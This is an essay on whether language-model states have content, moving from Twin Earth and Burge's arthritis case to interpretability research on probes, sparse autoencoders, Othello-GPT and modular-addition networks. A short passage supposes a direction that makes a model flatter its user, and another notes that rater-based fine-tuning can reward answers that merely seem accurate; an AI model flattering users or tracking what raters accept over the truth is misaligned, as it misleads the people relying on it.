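Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and Twin Earth's English speakers call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam imagines two men living at that time, Oscar1 on Earth and his exact duplicate, Oscar2, on Twin Earth.

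Putnam's own conclusion was about words. Oscar1's word "water" applies to H2O and Oscar2's applies to XYZ, although the two men are internally the same, so "'meanings' just ain't in the head". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts, philosophers went on to draw the same conclusion about beliefs:

1. Oscar1 and Oscar2 are in the same internal state, N.
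2. Oscar1 believes that there is water in the lake. Oscar2 does not, because his belief is about XYZ.
3. If believing that there is water in the lake were the same property as being in N, everything in N would have that belief.
4. So having the belief is not the same property as being in N.

It makes no difference whether N is a brain state, a pattern of activations or a step in an algorithm, as long as it is entirely inside the system.

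An opponent of the argument will question the second premise. Putnam defends it by considering how people use such words. When I point to a glass and say "this is called water", I mean to name whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and finding out what is the same liquid may take a great deal of science. An English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake that no one could yet detect. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson agrees with Putnam's conclusion but admits that the example may not establish it. One could insist that "water" applies to anything enough like water to be odourless, drinkable and good for sailing on. Putnam allowed some flexibility too. He wrote in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as differing in meaning from ours depends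 on why he is translating it, though he thought a dictionary-maker should treat it as different.

### Arthritis

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on undiscovered chemistry:

1. A patient who has had arthritis for years, and has many true beliefs about it, falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he accepts the correction.
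2. The same man could have had the same physical history, including every word he heard and spoke before that conversation, in a community where "arthritis" also applied to ailments like the one in his thigh.
3. In that community, none of his words would have meant arthritis, so he would not have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh.
4. So a person's beliefs can differ because of how other people use words, with no difference inside the person.

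Burge's argument applies to any word that people use without fully understanding it, which is most words. Burge also holds constant the man's behavioural dispositions and the internal steps that lead from what he hears to what he says. The argument therefore applies to functional states as well as brain states, as *What Is Externalism?* also concludes, provided that the causes and effects that define those states do not extend beyond the body. Putnam used externalism against functionalism in *Representation and Reality*. A functionalist could let functional states extend into the speaker's surroundings, but Putnam thought his argument from multiple realisation would then apply to the person and surroundings together.

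Davidson is not convinced by the arthritis case. He writes that until recently he thought arthritis had to be caused by calcium deposits. Suppose that he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, both say "Carl has arthritis". By Burge's reasoning, they express the same belief. Davidson replies that anyone reporting his belief to a doctor would add that he has an odd idea of what arthritis is, which suggests that the simple report was not quite right. Burge could answer that the report was true but misleading. More generally, Davidson argues that the content of one belief depends on the content of others, so no simple rule connects a word to a thought. This is a good reason for caution about language models, which may use a word as people do in most sentences and very differently in a few.

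### Two networks with the same numbers

People consist largely of water, so Oscar2, with XYZ in his cells, could not be a perfect copy of Oscar1. Two neural networks can be exact duplicates, however, because training is a calculation. If two laboratories start from the same random weights, train on the same texts in the same order and do the same arithmetic, they will end with identical weights.

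Suppose that the letters and cookery books of 1750 contain identical text on Earth and Twin Earth, and that engineers on each planet later train a network on them. Both networks complete "The lake is full of" with "water", and the same pattern of activations, v, produces the word in each. If the Earth network has a belief about water, externalists will say that the other has one about XYZ. Believing that the lake is full of water would then be a different property from having v. Counting the weights as part of the state would not change this, because the two networks also have the same weights.

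The problem also arises on a single planet. Suppose an engineer trains a small network to sound an alarm when readings from a greenhouse thermometer rise too fast, then connects a copy to a boiler's pressure gauge. If the two instruments send the same numbers, both copies go into the same state, r, which sets off the alarm. Yet r seems to be about temperature in the greenhouse and about pressure on the boiler.

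### What gives a state its content

Whether these descriptions are right depends on what connects a state with the thing it is about. On one family of theories, the connection is information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a strict version by the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p is 1, given the state and some background conditions. Looser versions require only that the state make p more likely, and by that standard language models have states that represent a great deal. One of the paper's examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues (2022) trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error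 rate of 1.7%.

What a state carries information about depends on its surroundings, so information theories distinguish the two planets, and also the greenhouse from the boiler. Their weakness is that a state carries information about too many things. The pattern v carries information about lakes, the words in the prompt, and the opinions of eighteenth-century letter-writers. On the strict version, a state could also never be mistaken, since nothing carries the information that p when p is false. Dretske's solution was to fix a state's content by the information it carried at the end of a learning period, so that later occurrences of the state could be mistaken.

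Davidson looks to causal history instead. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but Davidson thinks that all thought and language must have a foundation in direct connections of this kind. His example is Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule replica of himself with no past. *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography* (Leclerc 2005) explains that Swampman cannot mean what Davidson means by "house", because he never learned the word. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of GPT-J, the resulting network would answer every question as GPT-J does, but on Davidson's view its states would be about nothing. The implications for GPT-J itself are less clear, because the moon affected it only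 indirectly, by causing people to write sentences in its training data.

On a third kind of theory, teleosemantics, a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, and it gets that function through selection by evolution, learning or training. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is why hearts survived. Likewise, a state carries information about many things but represents only what its function picks out. It can also misrepresent, since a thing can fail to perform its function. But training kept r because it carried information about temperature, so the theory has the odd implication that the copy on the boiler would be falsely representing a rise in temperature while correctly warning of a dangerous rise in pressure. A defender could reply that the engineer selects r again, for a new function, by leaving the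 copy in place because it works.

The remaining approach defines content by a state's role in inference. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), notes that both Piantadosi and Hill (2022) and Pavlick (2023) think this suits neural networks. The two planets' networks draw the same conclusions from the same prompts, so on this view their states have the same content, and Twin Earth is no objection to identifying that content with something internal. But the role does not explain why the Earth network's state should be about H2O in particular. Pavlick therefore adds a causal theory of reference as a second component. Others use "long-armed" roles, which include things outside the system, such as the lake itself, so the two networks' states differ in content. Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss structural theories, which require relations among representations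 to mirror relations among the things represented. These theories do not distinguish H2O from XYZ, because both are related to rain, rivers and thirst in the same way.

### Whether text-trained models refer to the world

Someone could accept all this and still deny that either network's state is about any liquid. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than only one that people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about the vectors in language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, published in February 2026). They distinguish several things that people call "grounding", including links to sensory states, to other words and to a shared stock of knowledge. They argue that only *referential* grounding connects a representation with the thing in the world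 that it represents.

They answer that a state refers to something if it carries information about it, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if training selected the state because it carries that information. They think language models can meet both conditions. People write about rain because it rains, so text carries information about rain. This information is indirect, but nobody doubts that humans can refer to quarks or ancient cities, which they know of only from instruments and books. After a chatbot's initial training on text, developers usually fine-tune it by rewarding qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and accuracy depends on how the world is. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, then it has the function of carrying information about the world.

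The argument from fine-tuning has a gap, because the people or programs that rate answers reward the ones that seem accurate to them. Training therefore favours a false answer when raters share a false belief, and when they are right, it does not distinguish a state that tracks the facts from one that tracks what raters will accept. Goldstein and Levinstein, describing the case for scepticism, write that there is "no direct pressure to represent the world". The states could still be about more than words, since raters' opinions are part of the world. But the gap makes it harder to say that a state's function is to carry information about lakes rather than about what people say of them.

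Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. They think prediction alone may be enough in formal domains such as board games, where a state that tracks the position helps to predict the next legal move. Othello-GPT is a good example, but a complete record of the moves in an Othello game determines the position, while no collection of texts describes a lake so completely.

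Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient to solve the problem. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model that issues commands to a separately controlled robot gains nothing from the robot's movements. They are more impressed by systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of bodily movement, so that some internal states persist because they help the system act successfully.

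In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune the simple controllers that regulate machinery for success, and that humans judge the success in both cases. The two can accept the comparison, because they say explicitly that having states with content does not require a mind, understanding or consciousness. But then showing that a model's states refer to lakes is only a small part of showing that it has beliefs about lakes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but holds that it remains an open problem for language models.

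A different answer is that models inherit reference from the people whose language they use. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and said his concepts of the two were exactly the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference. Harding reports that Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue along these lines that the tasks language models perform make them members of the right sort of linguistic community. If so, a model's word "elm" could refer to elms whatever its training selected for.

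But Mandelkern and Linzen's argument concerns the words a model produces, and words can refer whatever is inside the thing that carries them. "Elm" in a printed encyclopaedia refers to elms, though nobody thinks the encyclopaedia has beliefs about them. It is also unclear how far the comparison with Putnam goes. Putnam intended to use "elm" as botanists do, and Burge's patient gave up his opinion when the doctor corrected him. A model often changes its answer when a user corrects it, but it may also do so when the user is wrong. The argument would support a claim about belief only if some internal state that produces the words also inherited their reference.

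### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes a way to test claims about what such a state represents. Let h(s) be the activation vector that a network computes for an input s, and let D be the set of inputs that make up some task. The activations represent a property Z if they meet three conditions:

- *Information.* The activations across D carry information about Z.
- *Use.* The network uses that information to perform the task.
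- *Misrepresentation.* It is possible for h(s) to be wrong about Z for some input s.

Harding does not present these as a complete definition, but as building blocks that most theories of representation share. For information, the measure is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H is entropy, or uncertainty, so I is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about Z. If a probe predicts Z well on new inputs, this quantity must be fairly high.

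To test whether a network uses some information, an experimenter removes it and sees whether performance suffers. Harding's example is "The man with the children [blank] at us", where the language model BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose a probe for the subject's number gives "singular" a probability of 0.95. A successful intervention might lower that probability to 0.5, raising the probe's uncertainty from about 0.29 bits to the maximum of 1 bit. If BERT was using this information, it should now find "wave" about as likely as "waves". Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so Harding requires the uncertainty to rise for every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble the way they do it. The intervention should also leave other information intact. The same activations may record which noun is the subject, and damaging that record would also disrupt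 BERT's choice of verb.

Representations can explain a model's failures as well as its successes, as another of Harding's examples shows. Suppose BERT, after training to judge grammar, rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it has represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb, in which case a probe for parts of speech should classify the word as a verb. If an experimenter changed the activations to mark the word as a noun and BERT then accepted the sentence, it would be reasonable to say that BERT had misrepresented the word.

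*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a nearly identical information condition and similar conditions on use, but omits the last condition, that a state must be able to misrepresent, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a particular task. Such success is possible, but it doesn't show that a state could represent something without any possibility of error. For belief, in any case, the condition seems unavoidable, since a state that could not be false would not be a belief that the tower is in Paris.

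The three tests would give the same results on Earth and Twin Earth. An Earth researcher would label sentences by whether they are about H2O, and a Twin Earth researcher would label the same sentences by whether they are about XYZ, but both would fit the same probe, remove the same information and see the same loss of performance. Harding deliberately avoids this difficulty by stipulating the task and studying mainly linguistic properties of the input, such as parts of speech. Whether "waltzes" is a noun in a given sentence does not depend on whether the lakes contain H2O or XYZ. But a belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is about a particular tower, and a researcher who applies the tests to that belief has to establish its connection to the tower by other means.

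### What can still be internal

One response is to look for a kind of content that the two Oscars share. Putnam calls a psychological state *narrow* if being in it does not presuppose that anything exists besides the subject, and otherwise *wide*. Being jealous of someone is wide, because that person has to exist. One common way to define narrow content is as a function from surroundings to ordinary content:

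f(Earth) = there is H2O in the lake
f(Twin Earth) = there is XYZ in the lake

Both Oscars have f, and so do both networks. Fodor argued that psychology should deal only with states that are narrow in this sense. Putnam thought this restriction was worthwhile only if narrow states were connected to one another closely enough to yield psychological laws, and he regarded three centuries of failure in that kind of psychology as strong evidence against the restriction.

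Networks may be better subjects for a science of narrow content than people. Given the same input and random choices, identical networks on Earth and Twin Earth will always produce the same output, so anyone predicting their next word can ignore the difference between H2O and XYZ. But narrow content is neither true nor false until someone specifies the surroundings. Saying that a model is mistaken, or that it said something it believed to be false, therefore requires ordinary content.

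A second response is to include the system's surroundings in the evidence for what it believes. Chalmers compares interpreting an AI system to a project Lewis described in 1974, in which an interpreter works out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. If those facts cover only Karl's body, they cannot determine whether his beliefs are about water or XYZ, so the interpreter also needs facts about his environment. For a model, these would include where its training texts came from and what its makers rewarded. Leclerc notes that Kim suggested something similar in metaphysics, which was to let mental states depend on the brain together with the relevant parts of its environment. This response keeps the claim that physical facts determine beliefs but gives up the claim that a belief is an internal state.

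Davidson thinks no such retreat is necessary. Describing a skin condition as "sunburn" presupposes that the sun caused it, and someone else's skin could be in exactly the same condition from another cause without being sunburned. Yet the condition described is still a state of the skin. In the same way, he argues, a belief can be a state inside the head even though people identify it by its relations to things outside. Davidson accepts that externalism, with some further plausible assumptions, counts against type identity, but he thinks it doesn't count against token identity. So this occurrence of v in this network could still be the network's belief about the lake.

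Burge argues against token identity too. The same physical event that occurs in the patient as he thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh could have occurred in the other community, where his thought would have had a different content. But a thought could not have had a different content and still have been the same thought, so the thought is not the physical event. Davidson agrees that thoughts with different contents are different events. To keep token identity, he has to say that the physical event in the other community would also have been a different one, however similar, because it would have had a different history.

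Leclerc objects that the comparison fails because skin is not about anything, whereas a belief is by its nature about something, however anyone describes it. The objection has some force, but sunburn is also by its nature an effect of the sun, and it is still on the skin. The objection shows that whether an internal state is this particular belief depends on more than what is internal, which Davidson can accept.

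Davidson also considers a skin specialist who may examine the skin but knows nothing of its past. The specialist can diagnose only what Davidson calls "sunnishburn", a condition just like sunburn except that the sun may or may not have caused it. Davidson denies that people are in the specialist's position with their own thoughts, because their words and thoughts get their content from whatever they regularly apply those words to. But researchers who have only a file of weights are in much the same position as the specialist. Even if they found the state that is the network's belief about the lake, they would need to know where the training texts came from to say that it was about water.

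## Identifying concepts with directions in activation space

To find which of a network's states is about a concept, such as lakes or bridges, researchers usually look for a direction in activation space. Knowing where the network's training texts came from does not identify that state. In 2013, researchers noticed that, in a language model of the time, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". The model seemed to have a direction for gender, and moving along it led from "king" to "queen".

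The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of the strong claim "almost certainly false" for language models. The weak version is well supported, but little follows from it about any particular concept. For example, researchers found that GPT-J linearly encodes the relation between a country and its capital, which often appear together in text, but they did not find a linear encoding of the relation between a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues argue that claims of linear representation are well defined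 only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data.

Someone who finds a direction d in a model and calls it the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge could mean one of three things. They could mean that activations lie far along d when the text is about the bridge and rarely otherwise, that later layers respond to how far along d the activations lie, or that the concept *is* d. The first claim does not imply that the network uses d. Even if the network does use d, the concept may not be identical to d, because the network may also use other things when it processes text about the bridge.

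Taken literally, the claim that a concept is a direction d fails because d exists in every activation space with the same number of dimensions. Identifying a belief with a list of numbers fails for the same reason. A more careful version also refers to the weights. On this version, a network *has* the concept of the bridge if its weights push activations along d in response to the bridge and make suitable use of the result. Thinking of the bridge on a particular occasion would then be having activations far along d.

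### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Such an autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a direction the autoencoder learned, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training penalises feature activity, which keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any given token.

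One feature in an autoencoder with 34 million features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all the passages that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. The feature detects more than the bridge's English name, since it had the highest average activation of any feature when the researchers gave Claude the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek.

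The label fits much less well when the feature is only weakly active. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature then also responds to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations for relevance. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, estimates from the resulting graph that the label fits fewer than a tenth of the activations, and that the typical activation occurs on text unrelated to the bridge.

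A response to another bridge is a mistake if the feature means "this is the Golden Gate Bridge", but not if it means something like "a famous landmark, especially that one". Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength of activation might reflect the model's confidence, in which case a weak response to a similar bridge would be reasonable. Other explanations they consider are interference from other features, faults in the autoencoder and a slightly wrong label. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

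"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether Claude uses its Golden Gate Bridge feature by fixing the feature at ten times its highest observed value. Claude then began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits the label. But no ordinary text produces a value close to that, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the direction does in ordinary processing.

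Switching features off during ordinary processing is a better test. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and compared the probabilities of "sad" and "happy". The two active features that most affected the choice of "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The features had the effects their names suggest, at values the text itself had produced.

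The experiments support a weaker claim than Anthropic's public announcement, which called the bridge feature "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". If Claude has this concept, it presumably uses it to name the city the bridge is in, distinguish the bridge from others and follow a story set on it. Identifying the concept with the feature's direction would require showing that all these abilities depend on that direction, by testing which of them remain without it.

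### Concepts and traits

Chalmers asks whether the "sycophancy" unit marks a concept or a trait, and amplifying a feature cannot settle that question either. If amplifying a direction makes a model flatter its user, the direction might encode the concept of flattery or a goal of flattering people, or it might simply cause flattery, as alcohol makes people talkative.

One could separate these possibilities by testing the model when it is not flattering anyone. If it has the concept of flattery, it should be able to recognise that a courtier in a play is flattering the king and explain why an honest adviser would have spoken differently. If the same direction is active during this task, and switching it off makes the model misunderstand the scene, then the direction plausibly carries the concept. A direction that is active only during the model's own flattery looks more like part of a trait.

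Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet seem to pass a test of this kind. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security holes and to abstract discussions of such holes. Another feature, which they studied in more detail, was active when a programmer had misspelled "right" as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling occurred in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and other errors in code. When the researchers increased its activation on a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they set its activation far below zero on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault. A direction used both to recognise a kind of thing and to predict its consequences has much of the function of a concept, though Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features also represent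 errors in code.

Chalmers adds that some features may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, and others to attitudes, such as uncertainty. So "feature" is a better word than "concept" for what an autoencoder finds, at least until someone has done the further tests.

### Features that split

The autoencoder with the bridge feature was the largest of three. The smallest, with about a million features, had one San Francisco feature. Templeton and colleagues found two features in its place in the middle autoencoder, which had four million, and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific.

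Researchers call an autoencoder's set of directions a dictionary. If Claude's concept of San Francisco is the single direction in the small dictionary, it is strange that the larger dictionaries replace it. If the concept is the eleven directions together, their number depends on how large a dictionary researchers chose to train, even though Claude itself did not change. A defender might compare the dictionaries to accurate maps of one city at different scales. This is a reasonable reply, but a city does not consist of exactly the items on one map, so the comparison does not support identifying the concept with the directions in one dictionary.

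The dictionaries also leave out concepts that the model has, so a missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a feature in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model may identify concepts without their own feature by combining other features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

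### One model, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders of the same size on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) For the language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000, 42% were. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

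Many of the unshared features made sense, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The other dictionary described the same model equally well without this feature, though a researcher who had only the dictionary containing it might well have called it the model's concept of such citations. The concept cannot be identical both to a direction in one dictionary and to its nearest counterpart in another, because the two directions differ.

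Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses. How much dictionaries disagree depends partly on their size and design, since earlier studies of smaller dictionaries with a different design found more than 90% of features in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent survey, reports that often fewer than half the features recur from one dictionary to another, though broader clusters of related features may be more stable.

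*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones that could learn very little, because some of their parts kept random values or because each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how well people or models can describe the features, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of targeted changes to a model's behaviour, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. So even if a feature has a convincing name and the expected effects, the autoencoder may not have discovered anything about the model's own concepts.

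Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which features each design found. When some features were far more common than others, as they are in real text, three of the designs found only 7–9% of the features and the best found 43%. All four still reconstructed the activations about equally well, accounting for 71% of the variation.

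Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, with many features recurring in nearly every dictionary and a smaller group in almost none. The stable features carried most of the information useful for reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation and other surface patterns. Although these features varied individually, they lay mostly in a subspace of activation space that was much the same across dictionaries.

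In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain how the individual directions can vary while the space they occupy stays the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie on a loop, and those for ages, temperatures and colours lie on other curves or curved surfaces. When the researchers moved the activations along such a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly.

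If the loop were a circle of radius 1 in a plane, an autoencoder might learn a dictionary with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, or one with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either dictionary can reproduce any point in the plane by adding its directions in suitable amounts. The second has a single direction for a day at 60°, which the first represents as the sum of its directions at 0° and 120°. The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the 0.7 standard the dictionaries have no features in common, although they describe the same circle.

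Within one network, the concept of a weekday could still be identified with the circle and its plane, and "Wednesday" with a region on the circle. The circle does not depend on which dictionary someone trains, and it affects the model's answers. It is also a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, since no single direction can represent all seven days in their repeating order.

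Reproducibility does not establish that an autoencoder's features are a model's true concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues note earlier work in which autoencoders produced plausible-looking features even from transformers with random weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that no general theorem shows that an autoencoder recovers a model's unique and complete set of features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a more modest standard, that independent trainings on unlimited data should yield nearly the same dictionary apart from the order and sign of its directions. Researchers can test this without knowing a model's true concepts, but a method could meet the standard by making the same mistake every time.

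### Black and white, mine and yours

Researchers can label an autoencoder's features after finding them, but they have to choose a probe's categories in advance. The results can depend heavily on that choice, as they did for Othello-GPT, the network trained only on lists of moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues first tried linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained copy. Non-linear probes did far better, so the network seemed to record the board in some more complicated way than along directions.

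Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for earlier linear probes for black and white.

The two descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot convert one into the other. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose the network encodes m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can then only compute a sum such as pm + qt + r, and call the disc black if the result is above zero. To be right in all four cases, it needs:

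| Disc | Turn | Colour | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine (m = 1) | black (t = 1) | black | p + q + r > 0 |
| yours (m = −1) | white (t = −1) | black | −p − q + r > 0 |
| mine (m = 1) | white (t = −1) | white | p − q + r < 0 |
| yours (m = −1) | black (t = 1) | white | −p + q + r < 0 |

Adding the two requirements for black gives r > 0, and adding the two for white gives r < 0, so no choice of p, q and r satisfies both.

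Nanda and colleagues then changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the corresponding direction to the residual stream, and checked the network's moves against the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The more complicated method that Li and colleagues had used, based on black and white, did almost as well, with an average of 0.12. This is unsurprising, because changing a disc's colour at any one moment also changes whose it is. These interventions show that the network uses a record of the board, but not whether it records discs by colour or by owner. The better evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that the directions are simple, and that some of the network's attention heads attend only to every other move.

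*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) treats the case as a warning against projecting researchers' concepts onto a model. The warning applies to the successful labels too. The network is not a player and owns no discs, so "mine" may suggest too much, and "belongs to whoever moves next" fits the results equally well. But the case is also encouraging, because one pair of categories failed as a linear description while another succeeded, so the experiments did not simply confirm whatever concepts the researchers tried.

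The record of the board also explains only part of how the network produces its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the complete board. They suggest that it also uses shortcuts that do not need every square. So a state may account for only part of the ability it seems to explain, even when the labels are well chosen and interventions succeed.

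### Adding on a clock

The evidence so far concerns whether a concept is some state of one network. Type identity across networks is the further claim that a concept is the same kind of state in every network that has it, and small networks trained on arithmetic provide a clean test of this. Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that had learned addition modulo 59. They found two different procedures, both of which begin by placing the numbers around circles.

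In the "clock" procedure, the network adds angles. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock is at 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or two o'clock. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, since

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

In the "pizza" procedure, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For nine and five, this point lies on the line that joins one o'clock and seven o'clock. So do the midpoints for eight and six and for eleven and three, which also add up to two. Each possible answer has its own line or slice, and the network only has to work out which one the midpoint is on. The procedure has a weakness that the other lacks. Four and ten are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. More generally, the signal shrinks in proportion to

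|cos((α − β)/2)|

as the two numbers approach opposite positions. The networks compensated by using several circles on which the numbers had different spacings, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. Which procedure a network learned depended on details of its design, including how it used attention.

This is multiple realisation at the level of algorithms, in networks that were not designed to illustrate it. Both kinds of network give the right sums, but the strength of the pizza network's signal depends on how far apart the numbers are. This difference affects how the network does its job, so it is more than a change of units. If knowing the sum were identical to carrying out one of these procedures, the networks that use the other would not know the sum, even though they get it right.

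McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two procedures are versions of a single procedure, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, though neither remainder is enough to identify it alone. On their account, groups of units in the networks likewise narrow down the answer in different ways, though only approximately, and the network combines the results.

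The findings of the two papers can both be true, because a clock network and a pizza network can differ in how each group of units computes its clue and still combine the clues in the same way. The later work therefore supports type identity for a more abstract state, much as temperature in general is more abstract than molecular motion in a gas. It does not support the claim that networks with the same ability use the same detailed procedure. Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case for type identity, because every question has one correct answer and any successful network has to conform to the same mathematical structure.

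### Similar shapes in different models

Results for larger networks are suggestive but less exact. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features for the board. Like modular addition, Othello has strict rules, so this is good evidence that different designs can arrive at similar internal structures when the task requires such a structure.

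In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that as models improve, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They compared models by measuring how many nearest neighbours an item has in common in both. For example, if two of the ten pictures closest to a photograph in a vision model have captions that are also among the ten closest to the photograph's caption in a language model, the overlap for that item is 0.2. More capable language models had greater overlap with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means strong agreement with a lot of noise or substantial disagreement.

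Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. After correcting for this, they found that most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare whole spaces. The remaining support for the hypothesis is a similarity in local structure, in that different networks place the same items near each other, though not at similar distances.

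Even if two models' neighbours matched perfectly, this would not establish type identity. The match would show that the models group the same things together, but not that either model uses the grouping, or that they use it in the same way.

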